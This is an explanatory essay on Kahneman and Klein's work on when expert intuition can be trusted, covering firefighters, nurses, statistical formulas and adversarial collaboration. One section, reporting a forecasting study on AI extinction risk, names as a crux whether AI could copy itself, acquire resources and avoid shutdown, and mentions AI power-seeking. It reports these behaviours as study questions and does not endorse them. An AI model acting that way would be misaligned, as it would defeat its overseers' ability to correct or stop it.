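# Kahneman and Klein's "A Failure to Disagree": when to trust expert intuition, and what it implies for forecasts about AI

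## Two schools of research on expert judgment

Researchers who study expert judgment look at how well experienced people judge matters in their own field, and how far others should rely on them. Much of this research concerns intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberation, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is about to get worse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such judgments deserve trust. They had expected to disagree. Kahneman, a winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. Klein had spent much of his own career studying people whose intuition worked and encouraging executives to use theirs more.

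Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics and biases school, which studies the mental shortcuts (heuristics) behind intuitive judgment and the systematic errors (biases) they cause. Klein is associated with naturalistic decision making, which studies how experienced people decide in real working conditions, often in a hurry and with a lot at stake. The schools disagree largely because they started by studying different experts.

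### Chess players, fire commanders and nurses

Naturalistic decision making grew out of research on chess. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported that grandmasters usually spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often don't consider the best moves. William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this in 1973 as a perceptual skill. They estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Recognising a pattern brings a good move to mind without a search through all the possibilities. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many patterns.

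Klein studied fast decisions outside chess. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a difficult incident from beginning to end, and most had commanded the crews there. The interviewers then went back over each story and found 156 decision points in all, meaning moments when the officer could have done something else.

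The commanders rarely compared options, though the team had guessed that time pressure would limit them to comparing two. Most did not feel that they had been making decisions, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest alternatives, including ones that only a novice would consider. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a kind he had met many times and knew what to do. About four decisions in five took less than a minute. Commanders compared options side by side in under 12% of cases, and nearly half of those came from a single oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week and was outside the local crews' experience.

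These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model. The commander uses cues such as the colour of the smoke and the feel of the roof to match the scene to a familiar type. From that match, the commander forms expectations about what will happen next and thinks first of the most typical course of action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying it out, then gives the order if it works or adjusts the plan if it runs into trouble. If no adjustment helps, the commander imagines the next most typical option. Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short summary on his website, states that the model's most critical assertion is that experience can make the first option a plausible one.

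One rescue in the fireground study follows the sequence closely. A semi-conscious woman was dangling from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander chose a way to secure her in less than a minute. He first considered the standard harness, but pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it from the front and saw that this would endanger everyone. A strap, another standard device, had the same drawback, and he could find no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind, and sent for one.

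But ladder belts fit sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers and fell. Another crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a rope would have worked better.

The model describes how experienced people decide, and Klein and colleagues were explicit that they had not studied whether the decisions were correct. They also relied on interviewees' memories of incidents, a few of them more than five years old, and did not formally check whether two people coding the same interview would code it alike. Later work with better records supports at least their finding that commanders do not decide the way textbooks prescribe. In 2015 Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey analysed first-person video from incidents attended by the UK Fire and Rescue Service, and found that commanders' decision-making departed markedly from the idealised models behind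 official guidance.

Experts of this kind often cannot say what they are responding to. One officer in the fireground study led his crew into a burning house and turned the hose on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water did not have the effect he expected. He noticed that it was getting intensely hot and very quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to a break in the usual pattern of heat, noise and the effect of water.

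The school's other famous case concerns nurses in neonatal intensive care. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. The researchers then took them through specific incidents using cognitive task analysis, a semi-structured interview method designed to draw out the cues behind a judgment. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the reverse of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up, the findings were confirmed with nurses from a different hospital and turned into a training programme. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied the same method to necrotizing enterocolitis, another disease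 of low-birth-weight infants, and again drew out knowledge missing from nursing texts of the time.

This is stronger evidence than the fire stories, because a blood test eventually shows who was right. Interviews about remembered cases help researchers find cues, but they are a poor way to count errors because they cannot establish how often a nurse had the same feeling about a baby who turned out to be fine.

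Klein's school also recognises that experts can fail badly. The 1989 meeting that launched it as a movement came a year after the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most advanced cruisers, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy responded with a research programme on decision making under stress.

### Clinicians, formulas and officer candidates

Kahneman's school grew out of studies of experts who did much worse. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl partly blamed neglect of base rates, meaning that clinicians became absorbed in one patient's story and forgot to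 consider how common the outcome was among similar patients.

Meehl was a practitioner himself, and mentioned being listed as one in the phone book in *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (1973), a later complaint about his colleagues' reasoning. His result has held up in a milder form. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found that the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

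*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reported the stranger result that formulas built to imitate expert judges usually predicted better than the judges did. Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated the patients from least to most psychotic, based on their scores on 11 scales of a standard personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to match that person's ratings as closely as possible, without using the true diagnoses. Of these formulas, 86% predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

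How can a copy beat the original? People are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist will rate the same profile differently on different days, while the formula applies that psychologist's own policy identically every time. Goldberg wrote the trade-off down exactly, with accuracy measured as a correlation, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

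formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighting of the scores predicts the diagnosis, Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings, and G is the agreement between the predictions of those two weightings. C is any real skill that a weighted sum leaves out, such as recognizing informative combinations of scores. Replacing the judge with the weighted sum that predicts their ratings removes their inconsistency, so Rₛ drops out, but it also loses C.

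For the typical psychologist, Goldberg's figures were 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C. With these values, the equations give a gain of a little over 0.07 from consistency and a loss of a little under 0.05 from discarded skill. The typical judge scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31, so the formulas often beat the judges they copied, but only slightly. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better than either, at 0.35, and a simple actuarial formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two reached 0.44. Kahneman and Klein took the study as a dramatic illustration of how much inconsistency harms human judgment. Inconsistency did harm these judgments, but most of the gap between the judges and the best formula came from the judges weighting the scores wrongly.

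Kahneman had seen the same weakness firsthand. In the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he helped to assess candidates for officer training. In one test, described in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011), eight strangers with their insignia removed had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. If the log touched the wall or the ground, or anyone touched the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper. They felt that they were seeing each man's true nature, and they graded the candidates with complete confidence.

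Every few months the psychologists compared their grades with the commanders' evaluations at the officer school. The forecasts were better than blind guesses, "but not by much". When another group of candidates arrived the next day, the psychologists felt just as sure as before. Kahneman was struck that the poor results, which he fully believed, hardly affected his confidence in his judgment of each candidate. This reminded him of a visual illusion, which still looks real after one has learned that it is false. He used the term "illusion of validity" for strong confidence in a judgment that has little or no predictive accuracy.

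Training does not seem to eliminate such errors. In their first joint study, in 1969, Kahneman and Tversky asked expert methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many subjects various experiments needed. Relying on intuition, the experts chose poor sample sizes and broke rules they certainly knew.

The heuristics and biases school illustrates how confident wrong answers arise with a question about a student named Julie, who is about to graduate from university and could read fluently when she was four. What is her grade point average? Most people immediately think of a number about as impressive as reading at four. They have judged how precocious Julie was and chosen a grade point average that seems equally exceptional. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average. Suppose, for illustration,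 that the correlation is 0.3 and that Julie's reading put her ahead of about 98% of children, two standard deviations above the mean. The best guess for her grades is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is ahead of about 73% of students.

This is called attribute substitution. When asked a hard question (what are her grades?), people answer an easier one (how impressive was her reading?) without noticing. Kahneman came to think the psychologists had done the same in the officer tests. They were supposed to predict how a man would perform in training and in combat, but they judged how he had performed during one hour at a wall.

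### A shared definition and two standards

The nurse and the young army psychologist each had an answer that came to mind by itself and felt right. Kahneman and Klein agreed on how such intuition works when it is skilled, and they took their definition from Simon, who had studied chess players. Something in the situation serves as a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and the information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote in 1992. On this view, a nurse recognizes that a baby is ill in the same way that anyone recognizes that a friend looks tired. She doesn't need to be able to name the cue, but there must be one, and she must have learned it.

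The definition suits both schools. It explains the fire officer's sixth sense without appealing to magic or denying that he had one. It also covers cases like Julie's, where a person who has learned nothing relevant may still get an answer from a mental shortcut and can't tell from the experience that it is the inferior kind of intuition. The founders of Kahneman's school called such shortcuts quite useful in general, but dangerous because the errors they produce can be severe. "A Failure to Disagree" is about how an outside observer can tell the two kinds of intuition apart.

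A good part of the disagreement was about how to measure expertise. Researchers in naturalistic decision making usually identify experts by the judgment of their peers. If firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less under one captain than under another, the first captain counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein add that this consensus has to reflect something objective about performance, even if nobody has measured it. Researchers in heuristics and biases prefer to compare the expert with the best statistical model that can be built from the same information, which is a much harder test to pass.

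Both verdicts can be true of one person. The most accurate of the 29 psychologists in Goldberg's data scored 0.39, against 0.28 for a typical colleague and 0.14 for the worst. That psychologist was plainly an expert by the standard of the profession, but the actuarial formula scored 0.44.

Each standard works only in some cases. Peer judgment is useful when colleagues can see the results, such as whether a fire spreads or stops. It is much less useful in cases like the officer tests, where Kahneman's colleague watched the same men at the same wall and was just as convinced. The statistical standard needs a reliable record of outcomes and many similar cases. Goldberg had 861 patients described on the same 11 scales, but no one has comparable data on rescues like that of the woman hanging from a highway sign.

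## How Kahneman and Klein worked together

When researchers disagree, one usually publishes a critique, the other replies, and the critic answers with a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman called this "angry science". In his experience, critics caricature a position, refute its weakest argument and claim to have destroyed all of it, and almost nobody concedes a point. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had published his first critique of Kahneman and Tversky's work 37 years before the lecture and was still criticizing it. Kahneman hated these exchanges so much that he stopped replying to hostile papers, a policy Tversky thought irresponsible.

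Kahneman's alternative was adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work together, either on experiments or through discussion. He and Klein relied on discussion.

### Several years of drafts

Kahneman started the collaboration by inviting Klein to work with him. In *Conversations With Kahneman*, a memoir written after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein dates the start to 2004 and says the active work lasted about six years. Kahneman remembered six or seven. The article appeared in September 2009, so if Klein's starting date is right, the work can't have taken seven years.

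Kahneman thought it should have been clear that he and Klein were both right, since expert intuition is sometimes marvellous and sometimes flawed. He proposed that they look for the boundary between the two. This let each man keep his own evidence. Klein could accept that the Israeli officer tests were nearly worthless and still believe that nurses had spotted infections early, and the two men could argue about what made the cases different.

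Even so, Kahneman and Klein began by trying to persuade each other. Klein recalls that they quickly saw this was fruitless and counterproductive, so they accepted their differences and moved on.

From then on they worked by talking and writing. They ran no new experiment and had no arbiter, so each had to trust the other with the text. Whenever Kahneman revised a draft, he pointed out any change he thought might give Klein misgivings. Klein admired this, and wrote that Kahneman never tried to smuggle an idea past him. He found it harder to accept Kahneman's readiness to start again. After a few years' work, Klein arrived at Kahneman's New York apartment thinking they were close to a final draft. Kahneman opened the door, smiled and said he was feeling mischievous, meaning that he wanted to make major changes.

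Kahneman said that he and Klein both had to overcome objections from their "tribes" of colleagues, who didn't want them to collaborate at all.

In a video for the website Big Think, Kahneman described the finished article as "a bit in two voices". Where he and Klein differ, they give each man's view under his initials. Both accept, for example, that organisations often resist replacing human judgment with formulas. Kahneman usually sees this resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt the value of formal methods.

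Kahneman had tried something similar before, with two friends who had written an aggressive comment on one of his papers. He suggested a joint experiment, but they turned him down, and one said a controversy would be more interesting. The day before his own snide reply was due, he proposed that they write a joint piece instead. They began with what they agreed on, then set out their conflicting views topic by topic. Kahneman thought the result was far better for everyone than the exchange it replaced.

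### Settling disputes by experiment

Kahneman's other collaborations were experimental, and they went less smoothly. The first, around the early 1980s, was with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They were studying a visual effect involving apparent motion and disagreed about the role of attention in it. They had a conference coming up in November, and Kahneman suggested running experiments beforehand to find out who was right.

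Kahneman would design a study that he believed Treisman could not explain, and she would agree in advance that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. Eventually she designed a test of his theory, the result supported her, and he explained it away as she had. They gave their talks in November but took another eight years to publish the work. Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book with Kahneman, says the couple never resolved the disagreement.

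Kahneman called this sudden ingenuity the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory. In a good test, they can't derive the awkward result from the theory without an extra assumption, and that assumption is hard to think of, so it is easier to agree for the moment that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to a slightly amended theory, which is much easier. They don't feel that they are breaking a promise, and think their only mistake was failing to notice that the experiment proved nothing.

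Kahneman had a later dispute with Ralph Hertwig, a former student of Gigerenzer's, over a famous problem that Kahneman and Tversky had devised. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this error because they judge how closely Linda resembles each description. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. He expected the error to disappear if researchers asked for numbers of people and worded the question more clearly.

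Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tested this on students, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Different groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted different descriptions. The error appears when one group's estimate for feminist bank tellers is higher than another group's estimate for bank tellers. Hertwig predicted that the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. After a first experiment, Hertwig and Kahneman could each propose one more. The table gives the average estimates.

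| Experiment | Other categories each student judged | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial study) | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 (Hertwig's proposal) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 (Kahneman's proposal) | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Each man got the result he wanted from the experiment he proposed. They had agreed that the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" would remove the error, but in the first experiment it did not. They finished with separate interpretations, and Mellers and colleagues wrote that the authors had not agreed at the start and still did not. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 repeat by an outside team, Chandrashekar and colleagues, with mixed results. The error appeared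 again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and the team found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording caused it.

The 2001 article also contains a protocol for future adversaries, and much of it guards against the behaviour Kahneman had seen in himself and Treisman. Before the first study, both sides say which results would change their minds at least somewhat, and how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter writes this down to prevent later arguments about what they said. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already used a similar one.

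Kahneman remembered the work with Hertwig as long and sometimes quite unpleasant, because both wanted to win and neither fully trusted the other. An arbiter helps in that situation if the rival theories predict different results for the same experiment. Kahneman and Klein largely accepted each other's facts but disagreed about how far those facts applied. They could not have learned much about stockbrokers from any single experiment on nurses or fire officers, so it made sense to sort through existing studies together. Experiments can surprise both sides, as the "who are" wording did, but a joint reading of old evidence is much less likely to.

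### How much they agreed

Kahneman and Klein wrote in 2009 that, to their surprise, they had been "agreeing most of the time". Klein wrote in his memoir that they "disagreed all the time", and that the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree", which Kahneman had pushed hard for, is somewhat misleading. In a lecture, Kahneman said that they had agreed on when expert intuition can be trusted, which depends on how regular the environment is and how well the expert has been able to learn it. But he added that they "did not really agree", because he was still a critic of expert intuition and Klein was still an admirer.

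In the article, the two men called their sharpest differences "emotional rather than intellectual". Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules led to stupid decisions. Klein still recoiled from the word "bias". In 2024 he still called himself a critic of the heuristics and biases school and was disappointed that it had paid so little attention to the benefits of mental shortcuts.

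At least one of the differences between Kahneman and Klein was about facts. Both thought that most intuitive judgments are skilled and successful, but they had different hunches about how common the exceptions are. When people have to rely on an expert without knowing much about the expert's training or field, those who share Klein's hunch will start out more trusting than those who share Kahneman's. The conditions the two men agreed on can't settle which hunch is right.

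The conditions for trusting expert intuition were not new. Kahneman and Klein acknowledged that James Shanteau, Robin Hogarth and David Myers, among others, had anticipated many of their conclusions, and Shanteau and Hogarth both commented on drafts. The article added the agreement of a prominent critic and a prominent defender of expert intuition, which makes it less likely that the conditions merely reflect the preferences of one school. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the conditions are correct, since the article reports no new data. Kahneman also said that he had met only a few people who, like Klein, were willing to settle for a draw.

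### Why bother if minds rarely change?

By 2022 Kahneman believed that, to a good first approximation, people never change their minds about anything that matters, and he included himself. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had relied on studies of behavioural priming, such as one in which people walked more slowly after being made to think about old age. When other researchers largely discredited this work, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

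Kahneman still thought adversarial collaboration was worthwhile. He always ended up on friendlier terms with his adversaries than when they started. He also believed that theorists, without being fully aware of it, design experiments that favour their own side, and that an adversary pushes for the experiments they would rather avoid. In all three of his experimental collaborations after the one with Treisman, the results were messy and both sides made wrong predictions. This disappointed him at the time, but he later saw it as desirable because it exposed weaknesses in both theories.

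On this view, onlookers benefit most. Kahneman borrowed an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that when findings go against a theory, it either improves or degenerates into a set of excuses. Kahneman thought that everyone can eventually see which is happening, "except perhaps the theorist". He said that the priming researchers never conceded, but that graduate students now know not to stake their careers on a priming study.

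In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. No one said the results favoured the other side, though five complained that their adversary had not changed their views enough. Nearly all said they would do it again. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who responded had finished or nearly finished a project.

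Kahneman's later work with Matthew Killingsworth on money and happiness shows that adversaries can sometimes settle a question together. Kahneman had found that happiness levels off above a certain income, and Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. As with Kahneman and Klein, each was right about some of the cases. According to Sunstein, they discovered that happiness stops rising at an income of around $100,000 among the least happy 15% of people, but continues to rise for most people.

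### Later collaborations on AI risk and consciousness

The Forecasting Research Institute used the method on a dispute about whether AI will destroy humanity. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 AI safety researchers and other specialists who were worried about this and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people selected for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. In an earlier tournament, such forecasters and AI experts had disagreed widely about the risk.

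Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and met one-on-one in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI.

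The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Otherwise, the two groups mostly cared about different evidence. The worried group's top cruxes were about alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' top cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

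The groups were closer about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI, and the median worried participant 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Some of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Kahneman and Klein could divide up professions because they had records of experts succeeding and failing, but nobody has a comparable record of advanced AI. Most of the shorter-term questions will resolve in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, *Results from an adversarial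 collaboration on AI risk*, leaves open how much a good record on those should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded larger collaborations to test theories of consciousness. Kahneman put the cost at $20 million for five projects. The theorists had to promise to take seriously any results that challenged their theories, and Kahneman predicted that they would break that promise.

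One of these projects tested global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. According to the first, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to the second, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and it probably arises mainly towards the back of the cortex. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports brain activity recorded in 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters. Proponents of both theories helped set the pass and fail criteria in advance, and neutral teams did the research.

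Some predictions held up, but other results seriously challenged both theories. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, but they did not.

Kahneman's prediction has come partly true. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the researchers declined to declare a winner, and proponents of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that theorists on both sides could revise the claims the experiment tested, about where and when things happen in the brain, and keep the mathematical or computational core of their theory. But leading figures from both camps signed the 2025 article,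 which says that the results challenge key tenets of their theories. Some of them also joined Gibbons, McBride and colleagues in planning another test of the two theories, this time in monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026).

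## How to judge whether an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein named two necessary conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Learning them requires both long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback, which Kahneman later counted separately, making three conditions.

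Kahneman and Klein's conclusions suggest a procedure for judging an expert's intuition, though they did not set one out themselves. Someone deciding whether to rely on an expert can identify the exact task, then ask whether it has valid cues and whether the expert has had the chance to learn them. The expert's confidence should not affect the answers.

### Name the exact task

A profession is too broad to trust or distrust as a whole. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, listed fields in which experienced people perform well and fields in which they don't, and three professions appeared on both lists.

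| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

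Shanteau noticed that researchers who found flaws in expert judgment had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found competence had mostly studied fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others. They believed that this is normal, and that nurses, physicians and auditors are examples. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a firm, but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell how well a firm will do commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, argued that even within a single judgment, experience may help auditors more with some parts, such as choosing which cues to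 look at, than with others.

It is hard to know how narrowly to describe a task when judging whether an expert has practised it. If described in enough detail, every company takeover is unique and nobody has practised it. Kahneman and Klein disagreed about such cases in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly. Kahneman would trust a surgeon who has done the same operation many times, but he was wary of intuitions about nearly unique problems. Klein agreed that acquisitions and other big corporate decisions fall short of high validity, but thought they had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. But he also said that nobody should act on a gut feeling without examining it first.

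### Ask whether the task has valid cues

A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a baby probably shows some sign of infection before the obvious symptoms appear. Share prices are different because if public information showed that a share was going to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up its price. Kahneman and Klein therefore treated predicting individual shares as close to a zero-validity environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable.

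A field can have high validity and still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but can learn to recognise favourable bets and will come out ahead over time. A single bad result is therefore weak evidence against an expert in such a field.

It can be hard to tell beforehand whether an environment has valid cues, and inferring this from the experts' results risks circular reasoning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts for a study published in 2005. Kahneman and Klein read his results as showing that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The experts failed so consistently that Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment and wrote that "the task is simply impossible". They asked readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler,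 Stalin and Mao had been female.

But if experts' failure is the only evidence that cues are missing, the missing cues don't explain the failure, so there has to be independent evidence. The argument about share prices provides it, because it depends on how markets work, not on how stockbrokers perform. Another way to get it is to measure how well a formula predicts the outcome. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, studied forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found that the predictability of the task was an excellent guide to the forecasters' accuracy. Accuracy differed far more between tasks than between forecasters, who did about as well as a linear formula.

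A formula's success shows that valid cues exist, but they can exist even when a formula fails. The neonatal nurses used some cues that were not yet in the medical literature, so a formula built from the literature would have missed them.

Kahneman and Klein also dismissed long-term political forecasting too quickly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out that Tetlock's 2005 study mainly covered forecasts of one to five years and had no data on whether longer ones are futile. The experts in that study struggled to beat simple extrapolation or specialists from other fields, but they did better than chance.

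Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting tournaments, identified the first superforecasters. Their success shows that political events are partly predictable, but mostly over a year or less, so it doesn't contradict what Kahneman and Klein wrote about the long term.

The 2023 study compared specialists with other forecasters, using forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. He had asked 13 people in the first year and 34 in the second how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the outcomes were known. For the three countries that did go nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea), specialists in nuclear proliferation had given average 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75%, against 51% to 54% from the other forecasters. The specialists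 had also given lower probabilities than the others to most of the countries that did not go nuclear, but they were further off about Iran, at 52% against 46%.

In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers scored how well people had told the two groups of countries apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over 25, while the others dropped from 0.93 to 0.89. The specialists had no advantage on borders, where everyone's accuracy fell more steeply with time.

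The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear proliferation has more regular causes than border changes do. A country needs certain means and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. He expects expertise to help most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone gets the answer right.

This evidence gives only weak grounds for optimism, because only three countries changed status and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving matters to give the forecasters a chance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into older forecasts and found that many were too vague to score or concerned things that nobody reliably measured, so they can't add much evidence. Still, at least one kind of 25-year political forecast has valid cues, so "zero validity" doesn't describe all such forecasts.

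### Ask whether the expert could learn them

Kahneman and Klein gave no general minimum for how much practice a skill requires, but said that most skills take less than mastering chess, which takes an estimated 10,000 hours. A small child, for example, needs far less practice to learn to tell dogs from cats.

Fire commanders, one of Klein's main examples, may get less practice than their years of service suggest. Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, cites an earlier count of 1,256 hours in command for a very experienced officer in Warsaw, or about 157 eight-hour days, with feedback of middling quality. Krasuski concludes that such officers fall far short of the tens of thousands of hours he thinks Kahneman and Klein require. Kahneman and Klein didn't require that many, and they also gave commanders credit for fires they had only imagined or discussed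 with colleagues. But it is still unclear how many of those hours went on any particular kind of fire. Opportunities for practice also vary among the environments Kahneman and Klein call valid but uncertain, such as poker and warfare, since few generals see more than a handful of wars but a poker player can see thousands of hands in a month.

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" if they tend to teach the wrong lesson. His best example was an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the people he picked out. When they fell ill, his intuition seemed to be confirmed. It therefore helps to ask whether an expert's judgment affects the outcome, and whether the expert ever sees the cases that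 would prove it wrong. A college admissions officer, for example, doesn't find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

Many professionals get good feedback on their short-term judgments but very little on their long-term ones. An intelligence analyst may learn within days whether they interpreted a troop movement correctly, but wait years for evidence about whether they predicted the course of the conflict, and even then the evidence may be ambiguous. Kahneman thought that success at short-term judgments makes professionals overconfident in their long-term ones.

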